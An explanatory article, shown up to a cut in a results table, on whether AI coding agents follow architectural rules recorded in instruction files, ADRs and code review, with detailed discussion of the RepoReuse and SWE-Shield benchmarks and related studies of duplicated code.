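# Do AI coding agents respect architectural decisions recorded in a repository?

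## What a repository records about its architecture and how a coding agent reads it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a repository (the version-controlled folder that holds a software project) to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known. People often use these agents on years-old projects whose developers have already chosen how the parts should fit together. New code can pass every test and still violate those choices. Whether an agent follows them depends in part on where the developers wrote them down and whether that text is included in the model's input.

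Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, defined an architecture as a set of elements, a form and a rationale. The elements are the parts that process data, the data itself, and whatever connects the two. The form is the set of constraints on the elements and their interactions, and the rationale gives the reasons. An architectural decision settles one such constraint. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard offered a practical test that counts a decision as architecturally significant if it affects the system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques, or non-functional characteristics such as speed and security. Forbidding one package to import another is significant by this test, unlike naming a loop variable.

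Perry and Wolf also let the implementer choose how to do anything the architect leaves unconstrained. A newcomer therefore has to know which constraints exist, and that is hard to tell from the code alone.

### One rule in four places

In a small, invented web application for a lending library, the folder `routes/` builds the web pages, `reports/` produces statistics, and `db/` holds the functions that read and write the database. A dependency rule states which parts of a system may or may not import which other parts or libraries. The application's developers have agreed on one such rule, that only the `db/` folder may import the database client, the Python library `psycopg`.

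Code that follows the rule looks like this:

```python
# db/loans.py
import psycopg
from settings import DATABASE_URL

def overdue_loans(member_id):
    with psycopg.connect(DATABASE_URL) as conn:
        return conn.execute(
            "SELECT title, due FROM loans WHERE member = %s AND due < now()",
            (member_id,),
        ).fetchall()

# routes/members.py
from db.loans import overdue_loans
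from web import render

def member_page(member_id):
    return render("member.html", loans=overdue_loans(member_id))
```

The code is a weak record of the decision. Nothing in these lines shows that only `db/` may import `psycopg`; perhaps no other folder has needed it yet. Perry and Wolf compared an implementation to a building without a skin, where every detail is visible and the design is hard to make out. Similarly, Kearns (2026) writes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that two packages may look to an agent as if they can depend on each other even though the project's architecture forbids it. If someone adds `reports/monthly.py` with `import psycopg` on its first line, the program still runs, the numbers are correct and the tests pass.

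Suppose a developer does that, and a colleague comments on the proposed change, "Please move this query into `db/`. We don't open connections anywhere else." The developer moves it. The rule now exists in a review thread on one past change and in two people's memories. Zarzycki (2026) observes in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* that human contributors learn a project's norms through review. An agent often starts its task without that history.

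Many projects now also keep an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that goes into the model's input automatically when an agent starts work. In the library project one line is enough:

```
- Only files in `db/` may import `psycopg`. Other folders call functions from `db/`.
```

The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, prescribes no fields or headings, so each project chooses its own wording. Kearns advises against lines like "Follow the existing architecture" because they don't identify a rule, and recommends naming two packages and stating which must not depend on the other. For example, the AGENTS.md file for Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, sorts the editor packages into three layers and forbids lower layers from depending on higher ones.

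An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short dated document that states one design decision, its context and its consequences. Nygard coined the term in 2011, though teams had kept decision logs before then, as *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on Martin Fowler's website, points out. Nygard's format has five parts (title, context, decision, status and consequences) and fits on a page or two. The files carry sequential numbers and sit in the repository beside the code. For the library project:

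```
doc/arch/adr-004.md                                    12 March 2025

ADR 4: Database access through the db folder

Context:      Three folders open their own connections. Every change to a
              table means a search through all three for queries.
Decision:     We will import the database client only in db/. Other folders
              will call functions that db/ provides.
Status:       Accepted
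Consequences: A table change touches one folder. Every new query needs a
              function in db/, even if only one page uses it.
```

If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the file and marks it "superseded", with a reference to the replacement.

An ADR gives the reason for a decision, which instruction files usually omit. Nygard thought the reason mattered because a newcomer who does not know it can only accept or change the decision blindly, and either may be a mistake. Zarzycki used language models to split the instruction files of several thousand projects into single statements, and found that 74.0% of the directives came with no reason.

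### What reaches the model during a session

A language model works only on the text it receives. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) calls the complete input to one model call the context, and the software that assembles it the harness. The harness also provides the model's tools, runs the commands the model generates, and keeps track of the conversation. A session is one run of an agent on a task.

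Suppose a user opens a session in the library project and asks for a monthly report on overdue loans. The harness first gathers the instruction files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex takes one file from the user's settings folder, then at most one from each folder on the path from the project root down to the current folder, and joins them in that order. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and in every folder above it. Since version 2.1.277 (September 2026), it can read AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md.

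The harness then sends the model the vendor's standing instructions, the text of the instruction files and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to list the files in `reports/` or to open one of them. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This cycle, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* treats as the core of the product, continues until the model answers the user instead of calling another tool.

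The agent is much more likely to see some of the four records of the db rule than others. The line in AGENTS.md is in the context before the agent edits anything. The agent sees the code in `db/loans.py` only if it opens that file, which is likely if it looks for an existing query and less likely if it goes straight to `reports/`. It also has to open the ADR to see it, because Codex gathers instructions only from filenames on its configured list, which doesn't include `adr-004.md` by default. The review thread is on a hosting service such as GitHub, outside the working folder, so the agent would have to query that service to find it.

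Mentioning an ADR in the instruction file does not ensure that the agent reads it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if the instruction file only asks Claude to read another file, Claude sees the content only if it opens that file. If the instruction file imports the other file, the harness inserts its whole text. The imported text takes up context in every session, however, and Anthropic warns that long instruction files reduce adherence and recommends fewer than 200 lines.

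An agent may not see a rule even when it is in an instruction file. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the agent first works with a file in that subfolder. A session that never touched `db/` would therefore not load a db rule in `db/CLAUDE.md`, although sessions working elsewhere need that rule most.

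Loading a rule into an agent's context does not enforce it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, writes more generally that the model weighs the file against the task, the code and tool output, and that nothing in the agent checks afterwards whether it followed the rules.

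An agent loses its context when the session ends, and the model's parameters do not change as it works, so a correction the user typed on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless someone saved it in a file that the harness loads again. Anthropic therefore advises users to add a line to CLAUDE.md when a review catches something Claude should have known about the codebase. Claude Code also keeps its own notes between sessions, called auto memory, but these are a poor place to record architecture. They stay on one machine, where colleagues' agents cannot read them, and Claude is designed to leave out whatever it could work out from the code, with architecture among Anthropic's examples. The db rule can only partly be worked out this way, because the code shows that only `db/` imports `psycopg` but not that this has to stay so.

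### How common instruction files are

The practice is new and has spread fast. Sharma counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, about 70 times the figure for August 2025. The earlier figure is rough because it comes from archived copies of the format's website, which listed "over 20k". The total also counts files rather than repositories, and a large project may hold dozens. About 719,000 of the files were at the root of a repository, where there can be only one. CLAUDE.md had reached 1.1 million files.

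Zarzycki's census is a better guide to established projects than totals for all of GitHub, which include many personal experiments. It covered the 22,854 repositories in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and recent activity as of 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root. The share rose to 59.6% among the 89 most-starred repositories, and ranged by language from 13.0% of C projects to 40.8% of TypeScript projects. Early that year, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found coding-agent files of any kind in 10.05% of 128,018 projects, but its sample was broader, so the difference between the two figures is not all due to growth.

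Architecture is one of the most common subjects in these files. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories and sorted their content into 16 types. Architecture appeared in 68.1%, compared with 75.9% for testing and 14.8% for security. A year later, Zarzycki applied the same 16 types using a language model, corrected for its labelling errors, and found architecture in 70%.

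Both numbers include more than rules like the one about `db/`, because a paragraph on what each folder contains also counts as architectural content, though it forbids nothing. Zarzycki found some statement of project knowledge in 86.2% of repositories with instruction files but a rule on that subject in only 54.3%. These percentages are approximate, because on a sample of 60 statements a human reader agreed with the models about the subject area only 43% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

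Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers keep editing instruction files after creating them, mostly by making small additions. Agents do a growing share of this editing. Sharma studied the 52 of GitHub's 100 most-starred repositories that had an instruction file. Leaving out one project with an unusually large number of agent commits, Sharma found that agents openly wrote 22% of the changes to these files in October and November 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. So agents sometimes read a team's decision in an earlier agent's words.

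### Drift and erosion

Perry and Wolf distinguished two ways a system departs from its architecture, erosion and drift. Erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It leads less often to disaster than to a system that is hard to adapt, but it also makes the architecture less clear and therefore easier to violate.

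In the library project, `import psycopg` in `reports/monthly.py` is erosion. It would be drift if someone added a function `run(sql)` to `db/`, and code in `routes/` and `reports/` began passing it queries. The project would still follow the wording of the rule, because no file outside `db/` would import the client. But queries would again be spread across the whole project, so changing a table would mean searching every folder.

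Later writers have not consistently distinguished "erosion" from "drift". *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) reports that "erosion" is a common name for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. A single broad term also suits agents' work, because the finished code rarely shows whether an agent broke a rule it had read or never came across the rule. Architectural drift in this broad sense is a growing gap between the architecture people intended and recorded and the actual architecture of the code.

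### Seeing a decision, following it, and keeping the record right

The forbidden import in `reports/monthly.py` can have three different causes, and people discussing whether agents "respect the architecture" tend not to distinguish them.

The decision may not have been in the agent's context. A developer can usually check this, because Claude Code can list the instruction files it has loaded, Codex can keep a log of them, and a transcript shows which other files the agent opened. If it wasn't there, the remedy is to move the rule to where the harness or the agent will find it.

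The agent may also have had the rule in its context and not followed it. To measure this, a researcher has to know that the rule was in the context and then check the code against it. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which the code follows a written instruction. But an agent that has never seen the db rule may still comply with it because it copied the pattern of a neighbouring file. A high compliance rate therefore does not show that the instruction file caused the compliance. To test that, a researcher has to run the same task with the line removed and compare the results.

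The record may also be out of date. Suppose the library's developers set up a read-only copy of the database a year later and agree that `reports/` may query it directly, but nobody edits AGENTS.md or marks ADR 4 as superseded. The team now wants the import. An agent that follows the old line will write an unnecessary function in `db/`, and a compliance count will score it as correct.

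## Whether agents reuse existing code: the RepoReuse benchmark

An agent opens code in nearly every session, and much of what that code shows is which logic the repository already implements. In the library project, `overdue_loans()` in `db/loans.py` is the application's established way to find overdue loans. A programmer who needs that list elsewhere can call the function or write another query that does the same job. The second query would be a reimplementation, which is new code that repeats the logic of a function already in the repository instead of calling it. A reimplementation usually passes the tests, but it causes a bug later if the library changes what counts as overdue and somebody corrects one copy and misses the other.

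Early agents did not always reuse existing code. *PAGENT* (2025), a study of failed patches by agents that used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, describes a task in which the human-written fix created a folder with the project's own `ensuredir()`. An agent running GPT-4o called Python's general-purpose `makedirs()` instead. Because the study covers only failed patches, it is weak evidence of how often working code duplicates code already in the repository.

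*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RepoReuse to measure whether agents reuse existing code. RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks each, across five Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each task, the agent has to write a new module with three functions. A good solution reuses the library's internal code and, from the second task on, the modules the agent wrote earlier in the chain.

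### How the benchmark decides what an agent should reuse

Scoring reuse requires knowing which functions the agent should have called. Ma and colleagues identify them from a reference solution, which a language model writes along with the task.

A program parses the library's source and builds a graph in which each function is a node and each call an edge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then starts at an internal function, below the documented public interface, and moves through the graph one call at a time, collecting functions that could serve a single task. The same model writes a requirement based on these functions, a reference solution that has to call them, and test calls. The expected result of each test is what the reference solution returns. Checks then confirm that the reference solution passes, that an empty one fails, and that the calls are real.

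A task's reuse targets are the existing functions that its reference solution calls. They are either repository targets, which were in the library before the chain began, or self targets, which the agent wrote in earlier tasks of the same chain. From the second task on, a task has on average 1.9 repository targets and 2.4 self targets.

The requirement never names the repository targets, because the agent could then find them with a text search. In the standard setting, it does list the agent's own earlier functions, with the module, signature and behaviour of each, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

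Each task runs in a fresh session, without test results from earlier tasks. The agent's earlier files stay in the library folder, whether or not they work. Ma and colleagues deleted the Git history and the library's own tests, which could have given answers away, and added the hidden tests only after the agent had stopped. They instructed every agent to reuse existing modules where that made sense and not to modify existing files.

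### Reuse rate, recall and duplicated chains

The central measure is the reuse rate, which Ma and colleagues calculate separately for repository targets and self targets. Recall uses the same denominator but counts what the agent read:

```
reuse rate = targets that the new code calls directly / all targets
recall     = targets that the agent read in this session / all targets
```

"Read" means that the agent opened at least one line of the function's body. Seeing the filename in a folder listing does not count.

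A target counts as reimplemented if the new code does not call it but does call at least 80% of the non-builtin functions that the target itself calls. The rule applies only to targets that call three or more such functions. One reimplementation makes the whole chain a duplicated chain from then on:

```
duplicated-chain rate after task t =
    chains with a reimplementation in any of tasks 1 to t / all chains
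```

Suppose the second task of a chain on the library project asks for reminder letters to members with overdue loans. In the first task the agent wrote `fine_for()` and `format_fine()`. The reference solution for the letters calls five existing functions, and the agent treats them like this:

| Target | Origin | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `overdue_loans()` | repository | yes | no |
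| `postal_address()` | repository | no | yes |
| `next_open_day()` | repository | no | no |
| `fine_for()` | agent's first task | yes | no |
| `format_fine()` | agent's first task | yes | yes |

For repository targets, the reuse rate and recall are both 1/3, but a different function accounts for each. The agent called `postal_address()` without opening it, perhaps because it could copy a call from the code it wrote in the first task. For self targets, recall is 2/2 and the reuse rate is 1/2.

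The new module opens its own database connection instead of calling `overdue_loans()`. `overdue_loans()` calls `connect()`, `execute()` and `fetchall()`, and the new code calls all three, so the overlap is 100% and the target counts as reimplemented. `fine_for()` calls four functions, of which the new code calls three. The overlap is 75%, which is below the threshold, so this copy does not count. `next_open_day()` calls only two functions, too few for the rule to apply. The chain is now duplicated. If the benchmark had four chains and one other was also duplicated, the rate after the second task would be 2/4, or 50%.

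The 80% rule is a rough proxy for repeated logic. Any module that queries the database directly calls `connect()`, `execute()` and `fetchall()`, so an unrelated query would also count as a copy of `overdue_loans()`. The rule would miss a function that an agent rewrote with different helpers.

### Results for four models

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. Each model worked in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, where it can act only through shell commands, and OpenCode, which provides separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. That makes eight combinations and 3,000 tasks. All figures are percentages:

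| Harness | Model | Repository targets reused | Self targets reused | Repository targets read | Tasks with all tests passed | Duplicated chains after task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8 | 71.1 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8 | 84.2 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 33.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9 | 67.7 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
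| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 55.3 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6 | 67.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7 | 86.4 | 61.4 | 72.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5 | 67.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 69.3 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 56.1 | 73.7 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 50.7 |

The model mattered more than the harness. Switching harness changed a model's reuse of repository targets by at most seven points, while DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Qwen3.7-plus were 20 to 25 points apart. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most, passed the most tests and left the fewest duplicated chains. Even in its better run, it failed to reuse about a quarter of the repository targets and 13.6% of its own functions, which the requirement had listed.

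Averaged over the eight combinations, the share of repository targets that agents read fell from 83.6% in the first task of a chain to 35.4% in the fifth, reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, and the share of duplicated chains rose from 13.8% to 50.8% by the end. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed, so a benchmark that only runs tests would have missed these changes.

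The share of chains with a reimplementation is cumulative, so it would rise even if agents did not become worse. If every task independently carried the same 13.8% chance of a reimplementation, 1 − 0.862⁵ or about 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks, which is close to the observed figure. The copies also remained once made, because the instructions ruled out changes to existing files.

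Reuse of the agents' own functions fell in all eight combinations, by 8 to 24 points. This is better evidence of a change, because Ma and colleagues calculate this reuse separately for each task. The fall may be partly because the list of earlier functions grows from three in the second task to twelve in the fifth, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

The drop in reading had little effect on reuse of the library's own code. Recall of repository targets fell by 48 points, but their average reuse rate fell only from 64.5% to 61.2%. Ma and colleagues think it plausible that agents copied the calls from modules they had written earlier. GPT-5.6 Terra on mini-SWE-agent reused slightly more repository targets in the fifth task than in the first, although it had read fewer than half as many.

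### Code never found and code read but not used

Recall distinguishes targets the agent never saw from those it saw but did not use. Better search or an index of helpers might have prevented the first kind of miss, but not the second.

Both kinds of miss occur with repository targets. Recall was 47% to 61% for combinations in which the agent viewed at least 900 lines of source per task, and 35% to 42% for those in which it viewed fewer than 700. Agents were also more likely to call a target they had read than one they had not. This does not prove that reading leads to reuse, because an agent may open a function it has already chosen just to check its arguments.

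When agents failed to reuse their own functions, they had nearly always read them. Recall was at least 98.9% in every combination. Reading a single line counts as reading the function, but the case Ma and colleagues describe in detail does not depend on this lenient criterion.

In the fourth task of a seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash on mini-SWE-agent wrote `center_within_groups()`, which subtracts each group's average from a column of numbers. The fifth task asked for summaries of centred values by category, and the requirement listed `center_within_groups()`. The agent read the whole function, then wrote its own type conversion, grouping and centring, in 262 lines where the reference solution needed 68. Its code passed all ten tests.

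A careful developer might not have called the old function as it stood either, because it returns rows as plain tuples, which the new code would have had to unpack before calculating anything. Many developers would have moved the centring step into a shared helper and made both functions call it, but the ban on changing existing files prevented that. The duplicated-chain rate may not count this copy. The older function calls `GroupBy`, `assign` and `itertuples`, but the new code printed in the paper calls none of them, so it probably falls below the 80% threshold.

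### What a list of earlier functions changed

Ma and colleagues also varied what the requirement told the agent about its earlier work. They ran all 75 chains with Qwen3.7-plus on OpenCode under three settings: no note at all, the standard list of interfaces, and the complete source code of every earlier module. The files themselves were in the folder each time. The figures are again percentages:

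| Note on earlier tasks | Self targets reused | Repository targets read | Tasks with all tests passed | Duplicated chains after task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 55.5 | 30.4 | 89.3 |
| List of interfaces | 67.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 69.3 |
| Full source code | 29.2 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 94.7 |

The list more than doubled the agent's reuse of its own functions, while the full source did not increase it. But with the list, the agent opened fewer files per task (13.5 instead of 27.7) and reused fewer of the repository targets (50.5% instead of 58.9%). If a team lists a few favourite helpers in an instruction file, agents may similarly reuse fewer of the helpers left off the list, although RepoReuse did not test this.

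Ma and colleagues conclude from these results that the bottleneck is "the agent's own disposition to build on existing code" rather than access to information. The experiment does show that access is not enough, at least for Qwen3.7-plus. Even with the source code of its earlier functions in the prompt, it called fewer than a third of those it should have.

This does not show that agents lack the disposition to reuse code, because the notes differed in more than their level of detail. The interface note stated that the repository already contained the modules and encouraged the agent to reuse them. The source note gave the files' paths and stated only that the same harness had submitted them in earlier rounds. A model could take that as a record of past answers rather than as code it can import. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that encouragement and format "cannot be fully separated". Separating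 them would require two more runs, one with the list but no encouragement, and one with the full source and the encouraging sentence.

Whatever the reason, a short note raised reuse by 38 points, so the tendency to rewrite depends heavily on the prompt. General advice had much less effect. All three settings included the instruction to reuse existing modules where it made sense, yet without the list Qwen3.7-plus reused only 30% of its own functions.

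The agent may also have had a good reason to rewrite functions. Qwen3.7-plus passed all the tests in only 30.4% of tasks, so most of the earlier modules it was building on, which it had written itself, contained at least one error. It received no test results, but it read the code and may have replaced functions that looked wrong. RepoReuse scores such a replacement as a miss. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, whose earlier code had the fewest errors, reused its own functions most often. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simple difference in ability. Comparing how often agents reuse correct and faulty earlier functions would help show which explanation is right.

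RepoReuse also scores agents against a single reference solution. An agent that solves the task with a different suitable function gets no credit, and neither does one that reaches the target indirectly. In the library project, `fine_for()` calls `overdue_loans()`, so a module that calls `fine_for()` reuses both, but it would score zero for `overdue_loans()`. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the collected functions into its solutions, so some targets may be functions that an experienced maintainer would not have used. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same tasks than for measuring how far agents fall short of good practice. Ma and colleagues did not have human developers do the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

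All five libraries are mature, pure-Python projects. Popular libraries like seaborn were probably in the models' training data, which could let the models call an internal function without reading its code. They would not have that advantage with a company's private code.

### Duplicate code in real projects

Field studies avoid the artificial tasks, but they have no reference solution that shows what an agent should have reused, so they have to look for similar code instead. Their results disagree.

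*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between agents and people. It examines 617 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) from crewAI, a Python project with many agent contributions. An embedding model turned each new and existing function into a vector, so that functions with similar purposes should get similar vectors even if their wording differs. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any existing function. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

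The gap is large and statistically significant, but reimplementation may not explain all of it. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a high value. If pull requests that add no function count as zero, a group that adds functions more often will also score higher. The redundancy result also comes from one project.

Huang and colleagues also classified the emotional tone of review comments in a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, and found that reviewers were more neutral or positive towards agents' work than towards human work. They suspect that plausible-looking code leads reviewers to miss the redundancy. Tone is poor evidence for that, since a reviewer can politely ask for duplicate code to be removed.

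Two studies of whole repositories found no clear rise in duplication. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared repositories that had begun to receive agent pull requests, mostly between April and July 2025, with similar repositories that had not. The density of duplicated lines rose by 7.9% where an agent was the first visible AI tool and fell by 0.9% where developers already used AI code editors, but neither change was statistically significant. For the first group, the standard error is consistent with anything from a 1% fall to an 18% rise. Repositories in this group also added about 77% more lines a month, so even a constant density would mean more duplicated lines in total.

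*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 long-lived projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Median duplicated-line density hardly changed in the Java projects (6.4, 6.25 and 6.35), while in the Python projects it rose and then fell (3.35, 4.30 and 3.55). Similarity between functions in the same project fell on two of three measures in Java and did not change significantly in Python. Projects had similar functions long before agents. In 2021, the text-labelling tool doccano had nearly identical deletion code in two files, one for labels and one for comments. In 2026, an Azure sample project had two functions that look up a workspace's identifier, one in the source folder and one among the tests.

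Agents could often rewrite existing functions and still produce these results. Both studies measured duplicated lines with SonarQube, a code analysis tool that looks for repeated text, so they would probably miss a rewrite like the one in seaborn. A snapshot also includes code written before agents arrived. The Java projects that Marchezan and colleagues studied grew by a median of about 6% a year between 2024 and 2026, so much of the code in the last snapshot is probably older.

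The results are much worse when only new changes are counted. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports an analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 by GitClear and GitKraken, two companies that sell tools to developers. Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose by 81%. Moved code, a sign that someone is reorganising a project for reuse, fell by 70%, and calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%. These trends are consistent with RepoReuse's findings, but they cover all commits, a quarter of which were AI-assisted, so they cannot show how much of the change came from agents.

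Like agents, human developers sometimes reimplement code they don't know exists. In the survey behind *Are There Functionally Similar Code Clones in Practice?* (2018), 23 participants said that functionally similar code can arise by accident, and one reason they gave was that developers "didn't know the other existed". It is less clear how common this is. *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018) reports few functionally similar pairs in real systems. It suggests that developers may know their own code well enough to reuse it, but also that the detection method may be at fault.

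A more recent study of code review, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), analysed 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the proposed change. One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." Only some of these comments concern a missed chance to reuse code. Others point to a file to update or a convention to follow, and some state a design rule that applies well beyond the change. The automatic detection missed about four in ten such references on agent pull requests and more on human ones, so a direct comparison of the agent and human totals is unreliable.

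Farrag instead compared comments across repositories of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in code files, the odds that a comment mentioned outside code rose by a factor of 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people, and further models showed no robust additional effect for agents. This may simply be because a larger repository has more existing code for reviewers to mention. Another possible explanation is that contributors see a smaller share of a larger project, but project members should then need fewer pointers than outsiders, and the two groups barely differed.

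## Design rules found only in code review: the SWE-Shield benchmark

Some design rules appear only in review comments, as the `db/` rule in the library project did at first. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents' code breaks such rules. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, pairs 495 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from six open-source projects with 1,787 design constraints taken from the projects' review discussions. A design constraint is a project-specific limit on how code may be written, whether or not a test checks it. The issues come from two older benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Both give an agent a repository and an issue, and count the issue as resolved if the agent's patch passes a set of tests.

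### A fix that Django had already reverted

Yu and colleagues open with a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Django can build a drop-down menu from a database table and limit it to rows that meet a condition. If the condition involves a second table, the same option may appear twice. In the library project, this could happen with a menu of members who have overdue loans:

```sql
-- One row per overdue loan, so a member with two of them appears twice
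SELECT members.* FROM members JOIN loans ON loans.member = members.id
WHERE loans.due < now();

-- distinct(): drops repeated rows by comparing all their columns
SELECT DISTINCT members.* FROM members JOIN loans ON loans.member = members.id
WHERE loans.due < now();

-- Exists(): checks for each member whether there is any overdue loan
SELECT members.* FROM members WHERE EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM loans WHERE loans.member = members.id AND loans.due < now());
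```

Django's public bug tracker has a ticket with the history that Yu and colleagues describe. In *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, Wesseling reported the bug and supplied a fix. The first patch attached to *Ticket #11707* adds `.distinct()` to the end of the query and includes a test. Luke Plant, a Django developer, committed the fix, but it soon caused a worse problem. The database has to compare every column to find repeated rows, and some column types cannot be compared. In *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, a user called urandom reported that a PostgreSQL column of type `point` now caused an immediate error. Another developer found that the fix also broke links to models with long text fields on Oracle. Plant reverted the fix because a release was close.

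The bug then stayed open for nearly ten years. Wesseling tried removing the duplicates in Python, which another Django developer disliked, and later tried grouping the rows by their primary key. Reviewers of the pull request that resolved it compared `distinct()`, Python's `dict.fromkeys()` and `Exists()`, and chose `Exists()`, which does not need to compare whole rows.

Yu and colleagues gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent added `distinct()`, the solution Django had reverted, and passed every test. A test would catch the mistake only if it used a database such as PostgreSQL or Oracle and a column type that triggers the failure. Wesseling had told the other developers years earlier that this failure was hard to test for.

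Plant gave the reason for the revert in the commit message, so an agent with the project's full Git history could have found it. The comparison of the three options, however, was in the review thread.

Using `Exists()` also has drawbacks. According to a later Django commit message, subqueries that prevent duplicates in Django's admin site made the site significantly slower on MySQL. A design rule may therefore hold only under certain conditions, which SWE-Shield tries to record along with the rule.

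### How DesignHunter extracts the constraints

Yu and colleagues extracted the constraints with DesignHunter, a program that calls language models in two stages. In the first stage, a model reads each review thread six comments at a time and lists the design suggestions with their reasons, leaving out procedural requests such as "please rebase".

DesignHunter then checks whether the contributor adopted each suggestion. It finds the lines the comment refers to and compares the first and last versions of the patch. If those lines changed, a model checks whether the first version goes against the suggestion and the last one follows it. If the suggestion was adopted, the model also records when it applies. DesignHunter keeps suggestions that the contributor did not adopt as evidence of alternatives and trade-offs.

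In the second stage, DesignHunter groups suggestions that address the same problem. Similarity of meaning counts for 80% of the grouping score. The rest depends on how close together the suggestions were in the project's history, for instance in the same thread. A model then merges each group into one constraint, or splits it if the suggestions turn out to address different problems. For the comment about `db/`, the result might look like this:

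```
Problem:     Where to put code that queries the database
Option:      Write a function in db/ and call it from the other folders
Reason:      The project opens database connections only in db/
Applies if:  The patch adds or changes a query outside db/
Example:     The code before and after the reviewer's comment
```

DesignHunter produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid.

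Yu and colleagues linked constraints to issues in two ways. Some constraints cite the review of the pull request that resolved the issue. Others come from elsewhere in the project's history, but their text closely matches a model's description of what the human fix changed. Two annotators checked all 2,458 proposed links, a third settled disagreements, and 1,787 links were kept, about 3.6 per issue. The figure of 1,787 constraints is therefore a count of links.

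### How the judge scores a patch

Three language models independently compare each patch with each linked constraint. They label the constraint satisfied, violated or neutral, where neutral means that its conditions do not apply to this patch. A label of satisfied or violated needs at least two votes, and anything else counts as neutral. Yu and colleagues then calculate three rates, which add up to 100%:

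```
satisfaction rate = patches that satisfy every applicable constraint,
                    with at least one applicable / all patches
violation rate    = patches that violate at least one
                    applicable constraint / all patches
neutral rate      = patches with no applicable constraint / all patches
```

A library patch that follows three constraints and breaks a fourth counts as a violation. The `db/` constraint is neutral if the patch solves the issue without touching a query.

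Two human experts reviewed the judge's decisions on 318 of the 1,842 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. Yu and colleagues do not report whether the judge was too strict or too lenient when the experts disagreed with it. A patch fails if it violates even one constraint, so occasional false alarms would raise the violation rate more when patches are checked against several constraints.

### Results for seven agents

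All the models date from 2025. On the SWE-bench Pro issues they all worked in the same harness, SWE-agent, while each agent on the Verified issues had its own harness. The figures are percentages of all patches:

| Issues from | Harness and model | Passed tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Passed and satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.69 | 50.20 | 37.15 | 12.65 | 22.53 |
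| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.43 | 39.13 | 41.11 | 19.76 | 13.83 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.18 | 40.71 | 43.08 | 16.21 | 7.51 |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.44 | 41.50 | 39.92 | 18.58 | 4.74 |
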